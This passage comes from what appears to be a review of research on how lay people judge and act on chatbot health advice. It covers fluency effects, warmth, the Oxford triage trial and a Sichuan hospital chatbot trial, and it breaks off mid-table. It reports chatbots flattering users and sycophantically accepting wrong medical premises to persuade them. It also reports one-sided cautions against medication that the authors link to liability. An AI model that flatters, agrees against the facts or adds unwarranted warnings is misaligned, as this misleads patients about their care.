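The design has other weaknesses, which Denecke and Gabarron mostly acknowledge. They judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without asking a clinician. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, so growing suspicion or tiredness may have affected responses to the later ones. The study included no answers from doctors for comparison. Because accuracy, tone and disclaimers did not vary independently, an apparent effect of one may be due to another. For example, the two inaccurate answers that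 people accepted most often were also the two in a tentative style. Hedging may have made them more believable, or their content may have been more believable anyway.

The reported margin of error for the two-point difference in trust, about 0.13 points either way, is also too small. It reflects how much the 115 people varied, but the statistical model did not allow for differences among the answers, and there were only five inaccurate ones. Another five inaccurate answers might have given quite a different figure. Shekar and colleagues used 30 answers of each type and a model that did allow for such differences, which is one reason their results were less often significant.

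### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely explanation is how obvious the errors were. GPT-3's errors were unintended, whereas Denecke and Gabarron asked Genspark, an AI service, to write both accurate and inaccurate answers. Some of the inaccurate answers were obviously wrong. The one about heartburn told a user to ignore the problem and added that "heartburn is never dangerous", and only 11% of participants judged it accurate. The inaccurate headache answer was more plausible. It suggested that the headache was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water, and 36% judged it accurate.

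Denecke and Gabarron suggest a different reason for the variation. People know that chest pain and fever in a child can be dangerous, so they should find false reassurance about these easier to detect than errors about rashes or heartburn. The results don't support this very well, since participants were best at rejecting the wrong advice about heartburn, and the wrong advice about chest pain was the second most accepted. The study used one inaccurate answer for each problem, so the wording of each answer may matter more than the problem.

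Readers' familiarity with the subject could still explain some of the difference between the studies. Most adults know something about heartburn and fever, but HealthTap users asked more specialised questions, such as whether medical marijuana interacts with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker. A reader who knows nothing about these drugs can judge an answer only by how sensible it sounds.

The response options also differed, but this can explain only part of the gap. Shekar and colleagues made participants choose between valid and not valid, while Denecke and Gabarron offered a neutral option. If every neutral response to an inaccurate answer had rated it accurate instead, the share judged accurate would have risen from 23% to 42%, still less than half of the 87% in the HealthTap experiment.

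To test the explanation properly, researchers would need many pairs of answers, with each pair identical except for one error. The errors would range from obvious to barely noticeable, and clinicians who did not know the source of the answers would grade how serious each error was. If obviousness explains the results, readers should get steadily worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones as the errors become harder to notice, and the decline should be faster on unfamiliar subjects.

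The harder case is probably more relevant to current chatbots, because most of the severe errors on the NOHARM benchmark were omissions, which are hard to notice.

There is a little evidence from newer models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 questions from a Reddit medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The lay raters gave all three models similarly good marks for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and usefulness in deciding what to do.

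Ten raters with an average age of about 25 are too few to represent the public. Their uniform ratings may also have been fairly reasonable, because the physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of any model's answers, so there may have been little difference in quality for a lay reader to detect. But the raters tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians had rated them more accurate and complete.

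## Why do people believe fluent text that is wrong?

People judge a text partly by things like how smoothly it reads, how sure it sounds and how friendly it is, which have little to do with whether it is true. This may help explain why the readers in Shekar and colleagues' experiments called nearly nine in ten low-accuracy answers valid. But the evidence for each of these effects is uneven, and little of it comes from medical advice. There is better evidence that people generally learn from bad advice only if somebody shows them the right answers, which seldom happens with health.

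### Ease of reading

People are slightly more likely to believe a sentence that is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and they judged the easy ones true more often. Repetition has a similar effect, probably because a familiar sentence takes less effort.

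Trusting fluent text is an understandable habit. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that articulate prose used to require education and careful editing, so polish was a rough sign of competence. LLMs produce polished text easily, whether or not the content is right, so polish is now a much weaker sign. Zhang and colleagues call the result a "Fluency Trap".

In one study, 81 people recruited online, none of them experts in the topics, read short summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were accurate, while others contained polished inventions, such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty" or a molecule named "Theanine-B". When the page gave no cue about accuracy, participants rated the fabricated texts 6.28 on a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual), and the true ones 5.78. Chance could easily explain the difference.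 One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed".

This experiment shows that lay readers can miss invented facts, but it gives less evidence about why. All the texts were fluent, so it did not test how participants would have rated a clumsy one. When there was no cue, the true text was always about quantum computing and the false ones were always about silk or matcha. People may feel surer of what they read about tea than about quantum physics, which could have affected the ratings.

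*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how easy a message was to process, although it used video. Viewers found a less clear version harder to process and rated its message 5.8 out of 7 for credibility, compared with 6.2 for the clear version. But 126 people thought the less clear video had been digitally altered, compared with 22 for the clear one, so suspicion rather than effort may have lowered its credibility. A better test for medical advice would present the same claims, some right and some wrong, in both easy and difficult wording.

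### Readers who cannot check the content

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described two ways people respond to a persuasive message. People who are able and willing to think about it weigh the arguments, while those who lack the knowledge, time or interest rely on cues such as whether the author sounds like an expert. Dual-process theories like this one predict that polished writing will persuade readers most when they know little about the subject, as is usually the case for people asking about an unfamiliar symptom.

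In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that patients and doctors judged AI medical information differently. The researchers interviewed 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China who had used AI to learn about their condition. Seven physicians then rated answers from four models, including GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1, to 66 questions based on those the patients had asked. The patients tended to trust AI when it seemed helpful and responsive. The physicians paid more attention to clinical accuracy and to whether an answer included the right warnings.

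Some of the physicians complained about omissions that a patient would have no reason to notice. One recalled an answer about metformin, a common diabetes drug, that mentioned side effects but played down the need to stop taking it before a scan with contrast dye. Another said an answer gave the pros and cons of ketogenic diets but did not clearly warn people with kidney disease against them.

Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for the impression of authority that well-organised, confident language creates when the content does not justify it. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine over human judgement. A reader with automation bias gives advice extra weight because a machine produced it, whereas the fluency illusion comes from the wording. Reminding people that a machine wrote an answer might therefore reduce automation bias, but it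 would leave the wording as convincing as before.

The interviews don't show how common the illusion is. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether good wording made patients believe wrong answers, and the patients and physicians did not judge the same answers. The patients generally said they would follow their doctor if the doctor and the AI disagreed, which would limit the harm, but only for people who ask both.

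### Mistaken signs of a human author

People also use surface cues to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and many of these cues are misleading. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read professional, dating and holiday-rental profiles written by either people or language models of the GPT-3 generation. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source only 50% to 52% of the time. Neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped.

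Participants agreed with one another more often than chance would predict, so they were not guessing at random. Some of their rules of thumb were sound. For example, they were somewhat more likely to suspect repetitive profiles, which were more likely to come from AI. But they wrongly associated grammatical errors with AI, which made fewer of them than people did. They also took talk of family and the word "I" as signs of a human author, but neither was a reliable guide.

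Jakesch and colleagues then used these judgements to pick out AI-written profiles that should seem human, and described such text as "more human than human". Participants judged 65.7% of these profiles to be written by humans, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

Newer models seem no easier to recognise. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports 2,318 judgements of news texts, covering six LLM families, and concludes that people could not tell machine writing from human writing, whatever the model's size. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) attributes such failures to a habit of inferring a text's origin from its detail and fluency, without verified information about the source.

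Jakesch and colleagues' result also shows that people form impressions of a text from predictable cues, which developers can exploit without making a model more knowledgeable. Training a model on graders' preferences could accidentally have a similar effect if graders reward answers for sounding expert. The experiments didn't test this, because they measured whether people thought a human had written a text, not whether they believed what it said.

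### Confident tone

Chatbots usually sound sure of themselves, but there is little evidence that this makes their errors more convincing. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, readers barely noticed the difference between the confident and tentative styles.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports that readers found scientific text more credible after AI models had repeatedly passed it on to one another. They also rated the final versions' level of confidence as more appropriate, at 4.74 against 3.72 for the original when the original was cautious, and 4.41 against 3.65 when it was assertive. But many rounds of rewriting probably changed more than the tone, so clearer wording may explain part of the gain. Despite finding the text more credible, readers did not become more willing to use artificial sweeteners, the behaviour the researchers asked about.

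### Warmth

Many chatbots are also friendly. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested the effect of warmth on 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice general knowledge questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed them the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. About half of the participants saw a neutral version. The others saw the same answers with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to keep exploring the topic together. All participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

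When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer. The estimated effect when the chatbot was right was almost the same size but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), which is why Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers. The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. That would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance, with little effect on people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Warmth had no detectable effect on how often participants chose the correct answer.

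It also had no detectable effect on whether they checked. Checking depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary web page for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so they apparently got no useful warning from the wrong answers.

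Participants rated the warm chatbot only modestly warmer than the supposedly neutral one (5.66 versus 4.78 out of 7), so a comparison with a colder chatbot might have shown a larger effect. Only seven people mentioned warmth when they explained how they had decided whom to believe, and four of them considered it a reason for doubt. Warmth may influence people mostly without their noticing, but people are also generally poor at explaining their own judgements.

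### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite suggests that training on human preferences encourages this tendency, and that models will accept an illogical medical premise to seem helpful. If a user writes that their chest pain must be a pulled muscle, a sycophantic model may build a fluent explanation around that assumption.

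Readers have less reason to check an answer that agrees with what they already believe. Someone who suspects a pulled muscle and reads that it is probably a pulled muscle seems to have received a second opinion, but the model may only have repeated their guess in better prose. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. This suggests that feeling familiar with a subject offers little protection, though it does not show that the answers matched what people already believed.

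Praise may also make people easier to persuade when the model disagrees with them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which LLMs argued for answers the researchers had chosen. If the model's first message flattered the participant, the odds of the participant later adopting its answer were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for how much the participant had initially disagreed. The researchers did not randomize when the model flattered participants, so this is only a correlation. GPT-4.5 used flattery in 40% of conversations, while GPT-5 used it in 8% of comparable ones.

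### Does experience correct the error?

People often use the same chatbot for months, which could teach them how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues' experiments mainly tested whether people learn this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. For example, they had to choose whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The instructions warned them that the adviser might sometimes be wrong.

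Over the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it disagreed with the participant whatever its record, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. In some conditions, participants saw the correct answer after each question. The shares who switched on the fifth question were:

| Experiment | Adviser | Correct answers shown | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
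|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | LLM | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | LLM | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | LLM | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | LLM | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, with 123 students, the fifth question was one that each participant had felt unsure about. Those who had seen the assistant make four mistakes in a row were less likely to follow it than those who had seen it get everything right. Even so, 61% of them switched to its answer. They relied on it despite having little trust in it, rating its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

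In the second experiment, another 128 students had the same kind of conversations without seeing the correct answers. About nine in ten followed the assistant regardless of its record.

These two experiments took place at different times, so differences between the students might have influenced the results. The third experiment addressed this by randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among those who saw the correct answers, 67% gave in to an assistant that had always been right and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among those who did not, the figures were 38% and 48%. This last difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that these students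 had learned to avoid the bad assistant or that they preferred it.

Feedback also made participants more likely to abandon a correct answer because of the assistant. Of those whose feedback had confirmed its record, 67% did so, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. A rough calculation suggests that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The feedback had shown participants how accurate the assistant had been, but not how to recognise when it was wrong. A health chatbot that is right 95% of the time would build up a similar record, and its regular users might be especially likely to believe the 5% of its answers that are wrong.

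Jones and colleagues put more weight on a different pattern, in which trust started high and mostly fell. In the fourth experiment, LLMs persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with them on the first question, before the LLMs had any track record. After four right answers the figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. But the 83% came mostly from cases in which the LLM was right, while on the final question it was right only half the time. An analysis that allowed for this by comparing more similar cases found a rise from 74% to 90%. So a good record probably adds some trust, even if people start with a lot.

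### Conversations, hints and human advisers

The hints in the third experiment help separate deference to AI from the effect of a well-made argument. Some participants saw only a line saying that the LLM assistant considered a certain answer correct, with no reasons. Across all conditions, these hints persuaded 17% of participants, while conversations persuaded 42%. If people were simply deferring to a machine, the hints should have worked about as well as the conversations, so most of the LLM's persuasive effect seems to have come from what it said. This fits Chen and colleagues' idea that wording has an effect of its own, but a conversation also supplies arguments and answers objections, so polished wording may explain only part of the effect.

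LLM advice was more persuasive than advice from other people. The fourth experiment recruited American adults online, with an average age of 37, and paired some of them with another participant who acted as the adviser. Across all five questions, participants ended up with the answer their adviser argued for 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. A good record made GPT-5 much more persuasive but made no significant difference for human advisers.

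The human advisers were ordinary participants, so this result does not show that the public would believe a chatbot over a doctor. They often knew little about the question, had to argue against their own answer about half the time, and wrote messages about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. The LLM did not gain by passing as human, because 94% of those who talked to it recognised it as AI.

LLMs were more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones, but only with people who were already confident. Combining cases from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth gave an LLM an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% confident in their own answer, and about one point with people who were 50% confident. This is roughly what dual-process theories predict, since people with firm knowledge can test an argument against it.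 The advantage did not appear with bare hints, so people may need to hear the case for a false answer before they can see its weaknesses.

Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Those who described themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were a little more resistant.

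Without feedback, people often rejected the assistant's false answers on subjects they felt sure about, but followed it on the last question as readily as people whose assistant had been right. They seem to have kept their own answers without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. Similarly, a patient might notice that a chatbot is wrong about their job or home town and still accept what it says about their kidneys.

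The questions in these experiments were not medical, and the participants in the first three were students at one American university, averaging about 21 years old. They were not paid for accuracy and lost nothing by being wrong. The assistant had also been instructed to defend its answers, whereas a normal chatbot makes mistakes by accident and might back down when challenged. These differences make it unsafe to apply the percentages to health. The finding about feedback is more likely to carry over, because it appeared both across the first two experiments and in the randomised third.

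### Why health gives poor feedback

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life may come late, depend on many other causes or never come. Feedback on medical advice has all of these problems. Many illnesses get better without treatment, so bad advice is often followed by recovery. Suppose 100 people with a sudden, severe headache all need an urgent examination, but a chatbot tells them to rest at home. Five turn out to have a dangerous condition. The other 95 recover and have reason to think the advice was good.

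Experience can also lead people to rely too little on good advice, for similar reasons. A person who starts taking a blood pressure tablet may feel dizzy within days, but will never notice the stroke it prevents ten years later. If they judge the advice by how they feel, they may stop taking the tablet and trust the chatbot less in future.

Omissions are even harder to learn from. If an answer leaves out a test that would have found a disease early, the patient may only discover the disease later and never connect it with the answer. A clinician can provide the prompt, authoritative correction that participants received in the experiments, but many of the AI users in KFF's poll did not follow up with a provider, and those who did may not have shown the clinician what the chatbot said.

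### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who recognise that they don't know the answer to a medical question have a reason to ask a pharmacist or doctor. AI advice may weaken this safeguard. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose details that the model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

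Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI, but only 6% when they could ask it. In a repeat of the experiment, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. People with AI were also more confident and less accurate. When no money was at stake, their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without AI, but they answered only 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5%. Some people must therefore have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

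Marcoccia and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they say that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and someone whose chatbot is usually right might reasonably expect it to know the colour of a uniform. The experiments show how readily a confident answer replaces uncertainty, but they do not show that people were unreasonable to accept it, or whether the effect would be as strong with a model that was usually right.

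Money made people somewhat more careful. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When the researchers reminded them of this at every question, those who could consult the AI asked it for help less often and were right more often. They declined 8% of questions, up from 2%, but people who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41%. A health decision matters far more than ten cents, so patients may be more cautious, though illness can also make a definite answer more welcome.

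In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Participants declined only 1% of the questions when no money was at stake, compared with 35% without AI. People who search for a symptom online and see an AI summary above the results are in much the same position, since they get an answer before deciding whether they want one.

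## What happens when people consult a chatbot about their health?

People who consult a chatbot about symptoms get much less help from it than its test scores suggest. In a large British trial, three LLMs working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did worse than a group who mostly searched the web. In a Chinese hospital, offering patients a chatbot before their appointments changed how often doctors prescribed drugs and ordered tests, but it is unclear whether the patients were better off. The evidence on how often people follow a chatbot's advice at home is weaker because most of it is self-reported.

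### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to decide what kind of care they would need if the problems were their own. People commonly use chatbots to help with this decision. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people in KFF's polling who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

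Doctors wrote the ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. In another, a new mother is constantly out of breath and exhausted. Each scenario also includes details of the patient's life and medical history that are irrelevant to the problem, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

Participants chose which of five levels of care they needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario, and a participant's list counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' combined list.

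The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs or to a control group. The LLMs were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as that of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, to see how well they did without a person in between.

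| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

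The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the three chatbot groups combined. Its members were also more likely to name a serious condition that a doctor would want to rule out. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

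The level of care is probably the more important result, because someone who goes to an emergency department without knowing what is wrong will still see a doctor. The chatbots made no detectable difference on that measure. Yet participants who had used GPT-4o were significantly more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

The gap between the models' 95% and the participants' 35% may exaggerate how much accuracy was lost when people used a chatbot. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more conditions when used alone, part of their advantage came from giving more answers.

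The models were also much better at naming conditions than at choosing the right level of care, which they did in only 56% of cases on average when given the whole scenario. Even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the model's advice exactly would have chosen the wrong level of care more than four times in ten.

### Where the right answers were lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Participants then left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers, a larger loss than the drop from 95% to 69%.

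To understand the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, says that mistakes appeared to be the user's fault about half the time. This seems harsh, because the researchers counted incomplete messages, not mistakes, and patients can't be expected to know which details matter. Doctors get those details by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which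 the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final one in 66 cases. The chatbots in the Oxford trial had no referral letter and often only part of the history.

The models also made errors. In two of the 30 conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave the participant part of an American phone number and also advised calling the Australian emergency line.

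The second loss occurred when participants chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

In the reading experiments, people judged whole answers, but in a real conversation the same reply can contain both right and wrong suggestions. A person who trusts or distrusts the chatbot as a whole will therefore make mistakes either way. People need to tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones, which these participants could barely do. When the researchers asked for their reasons, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

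Some people managed better. One participant, whose scenario described kidney stone pain, noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and directed it back to the right condition. Another withheld a piece of information and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

### Two descriptions of one headache

In the cinema scenario, the student has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Two participants described the symptoms to GPT-4o, in messages printed by The Star, and got opposite advice. One reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and an over-the-counter painkiller. The other also mentioned a stiff neck and trouble with light, but said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever". GPT-4o told this person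 to go to an emergency room, because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

Andrew Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences", but the first participant had left out an important detail, that the headache started suddenly. A headache that starts suddenly and is the worst of someone's life is a standard warning sign of a brain haemorrhage, so there was a medical reason for GPT-4o to respond to the messages differently.

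The first reply was still dangerous. A bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis however it starts, so the participant had already said enough to justify urgent care. GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache began, but it gave a complete, tidy answer without asking. Nothing in the answer would have shown a lay user that it depended on that missing detail.

### Would newer models do better?

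The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. OpenAI has since retired the ChatGPT model used in the trial. A company spokesperson told the newspaper that ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Both claims rest on OpenAI's own data. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, argued in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that more medical knowledge would have helped little, because the models were already very accurate and "the problem was interaction with people".

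Mahdi's point applies to naming conditions, where the models had little room left to improve. It applies less to choosing the level of care, which the models often got wrong on their own. Newer models could also improve the interaction, for example by asking for missing details or by committing to one clear recommendation. A new trial with current models and real users is needed to test whether they improve it enough for people to do better than with a web search.

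The usual tests of new models cannot show what happens when people consult a chatbot about their health. Bean and colleagues scored the three LLMs on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the answers from people using it were right. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. They were also unnaturally consistent, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. How well they did at naming the condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did.

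The trial has limits that a newer model would not remove. Participants were not ill, were paid £2.25 and had nothing at stake. People in real pain might describe it more fully, since they would not have to copy the details from a page, but fear might also make their descriptions less clear. The control group also had access to the NHS website, so chatbots might compare better in a country without such a good free source.

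### A chatbot before the appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied real patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Patients there book directly with specialists and have no family doctor to advise them first. The average consultation lasts about nine minutes, so they have little time to ask questions.

The experiment ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025. When a patient booked online with one of 117 doctors, the researchers randomly decided whether the patient would receive a link to a medical chatbot, usually about a day before the appointment. Another 62 doctors saw only patients without a link, so the researchers could check whether doctors who met chatbot users began to treat everyone differently. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits to the 117 doctors. Patients had received a link before 5,828 of these visits, and they used it in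 998 cases (17%). Younger people, men, people in work and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

The researchers analysed 1,192 messages and replies from 956 visits, so the patient sent only one message in at least three quarters of the visits. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong.

Because so few patients used the chatbot, there are two ways to state its effect. One is the difference between all patients who were offered it and all who were not. The other is an estimate for those who actually used it, which is roughly the first figure divided by the 17% take-up. In percentage points, the effects were:

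| | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Visit led to any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Prescription for traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Prescription for antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Visit included a diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Patient returned within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

Before these changes, nearly nine in ten visits ended with a prescription and just over a fifth included a test. Spending on drugs fell slightly, but total spending did not change significantly. The drop in return visits is the least certain result, because it was only marginally significant in the main analysis and not even marginally significant in a stricter one that allowed for similarities among patients of the same doctor.

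The figures in the first column are more reliable because they rest directly on random assignment. Those in the second also depend on the offer having had no effect on people who ignored it. A drop of 27 percentage points is very large for what was usually one message and one reply. This estimate applies only to people who chose to use the chatbot, who may have been unusually willing to question a prescription.

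### How the chatbot's caution reached the doctor

Patients seldom asked the chatbot about drugs or tests, but the chatbot often brought them up. Patients mentioned medication in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned it in 59% of its replies. For tests, the figures were 9% and 58%.

The chatbot cautioned patients about medication far more often than about diagnostic tests. It warned of side effects, self-medication or similar risks 70% of the time when it mentioned ordinary medication, 88% for antibiotics and 91% for traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned a test, it recommended the test without any caution 94.5% of the time. A patient who read this would arrive at the hospital warier of drugs and keener on tests, and the treatment patients received changed in the same direction.

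Patients probably passed the advice on to their doctors themselves. In the survey after the visit, 81% of those who had used the chatbot said they had told their doctor about it. The effects occurred mainly among doctors who had said they were open to what patients learn elsewhere, and were mostly absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow the doctor's recommendations. Traditional Chinese medicine prescriptions fell most among doctors who had prescribed it heavily before the experiment.

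Doctors did not change how they treated patients who had not received a link, and their prescribing returned to normal as soon as the experiment ended. The effect on testing may have lasted longer for patients who had received one. When they visited the hospital again between October and December, doctors were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to order a test for them, although this result was only marginally significant. The effect on their prescriptions had disappeared.

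Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the one-sided advice to developers' fear of liability. A company could be sued if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, but it bears none of the cost of an unnecessary scan. As evidence, they note that the aims listed in OpenAI's published guidelines for its models included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. They also gave the patients' opening messages to six other LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time, but they recommended medication without caution between 10% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers argue that a neutral reading of the medical evidence would not vary so much between developers.

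The variation suggests that design choices matter, but it doesn't show that liability is the reason for them. Drugs have side effects that most tests do not, and a chatbot that cannot examine people has good reason to suggest they see someone who can. Leaflets and health websites also attach warnings to nearly every drug, so a model could have learned the habit from them. Some of the variation comes from the scoring, because GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something and the researchers counted this as a recommendation without caution. The experiment still shows that caution in a chatbot's wording can affect medical care even when a doctor makes the final decision.

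### Why the net benefit is unclear

Chen, Li and colleagues do not say whether the chatbot did more good than harm. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for drugs the patient needed. An extra test can also either find a disease early or just cost money. Hospital records show what doctors ordered but not what each patient should have received, so nobody can tell how often the chatbot's advice was right, and therefore whether patients relied on it too much or too little.

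In the surveys, 84.5% of patients who had received a link said they intended to follow the doctor's recommendations fully, compared with about 90% of those who had not. Patients with a link were also slightly less satisfied and found communication with the doctor less smooth. Doctors who saw chatbot users tended to report that these patients described their symptoms more clearly and were easier to talk to, but they too thought the patients were less likely to follow advice.

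Lower compliance would be harmful if the doctors' advice was good, but the survey evidence that compliance fell is fairly weak. Only 13% of patients answered, and those who had received a link were less likely to do so. The drop is also suspiciously large. If only 17% of the respondents with a link had used it, and the others were unaffected, compliance among users would have had to fall by about 32 percentage points. More likely, chatbot users were overrepresented among the respondents, or the two groups who answered differed in other ways. Hospital records show no significant difference in whether patients bought the drugs or completed the tests that doctors had ordered.

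The results may also depend on how much doctors already prescribe. Where they prescribe less, a cautious chatbot has fewer unnecessary prescriptions to prevent and might deter more people from getting prescriptions they need.

### Do people follow and check the advice?

Neither experiment shows what people do with a chatbot's advice when no doctor or researcher is involved. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people in several countries about the online health information they had used in the past year. Only 63 had used an LLM chatbot. The survey dates from May 2024, when chatbots were a less common source of health advice than they are now.

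| Source | Users | Cross-checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
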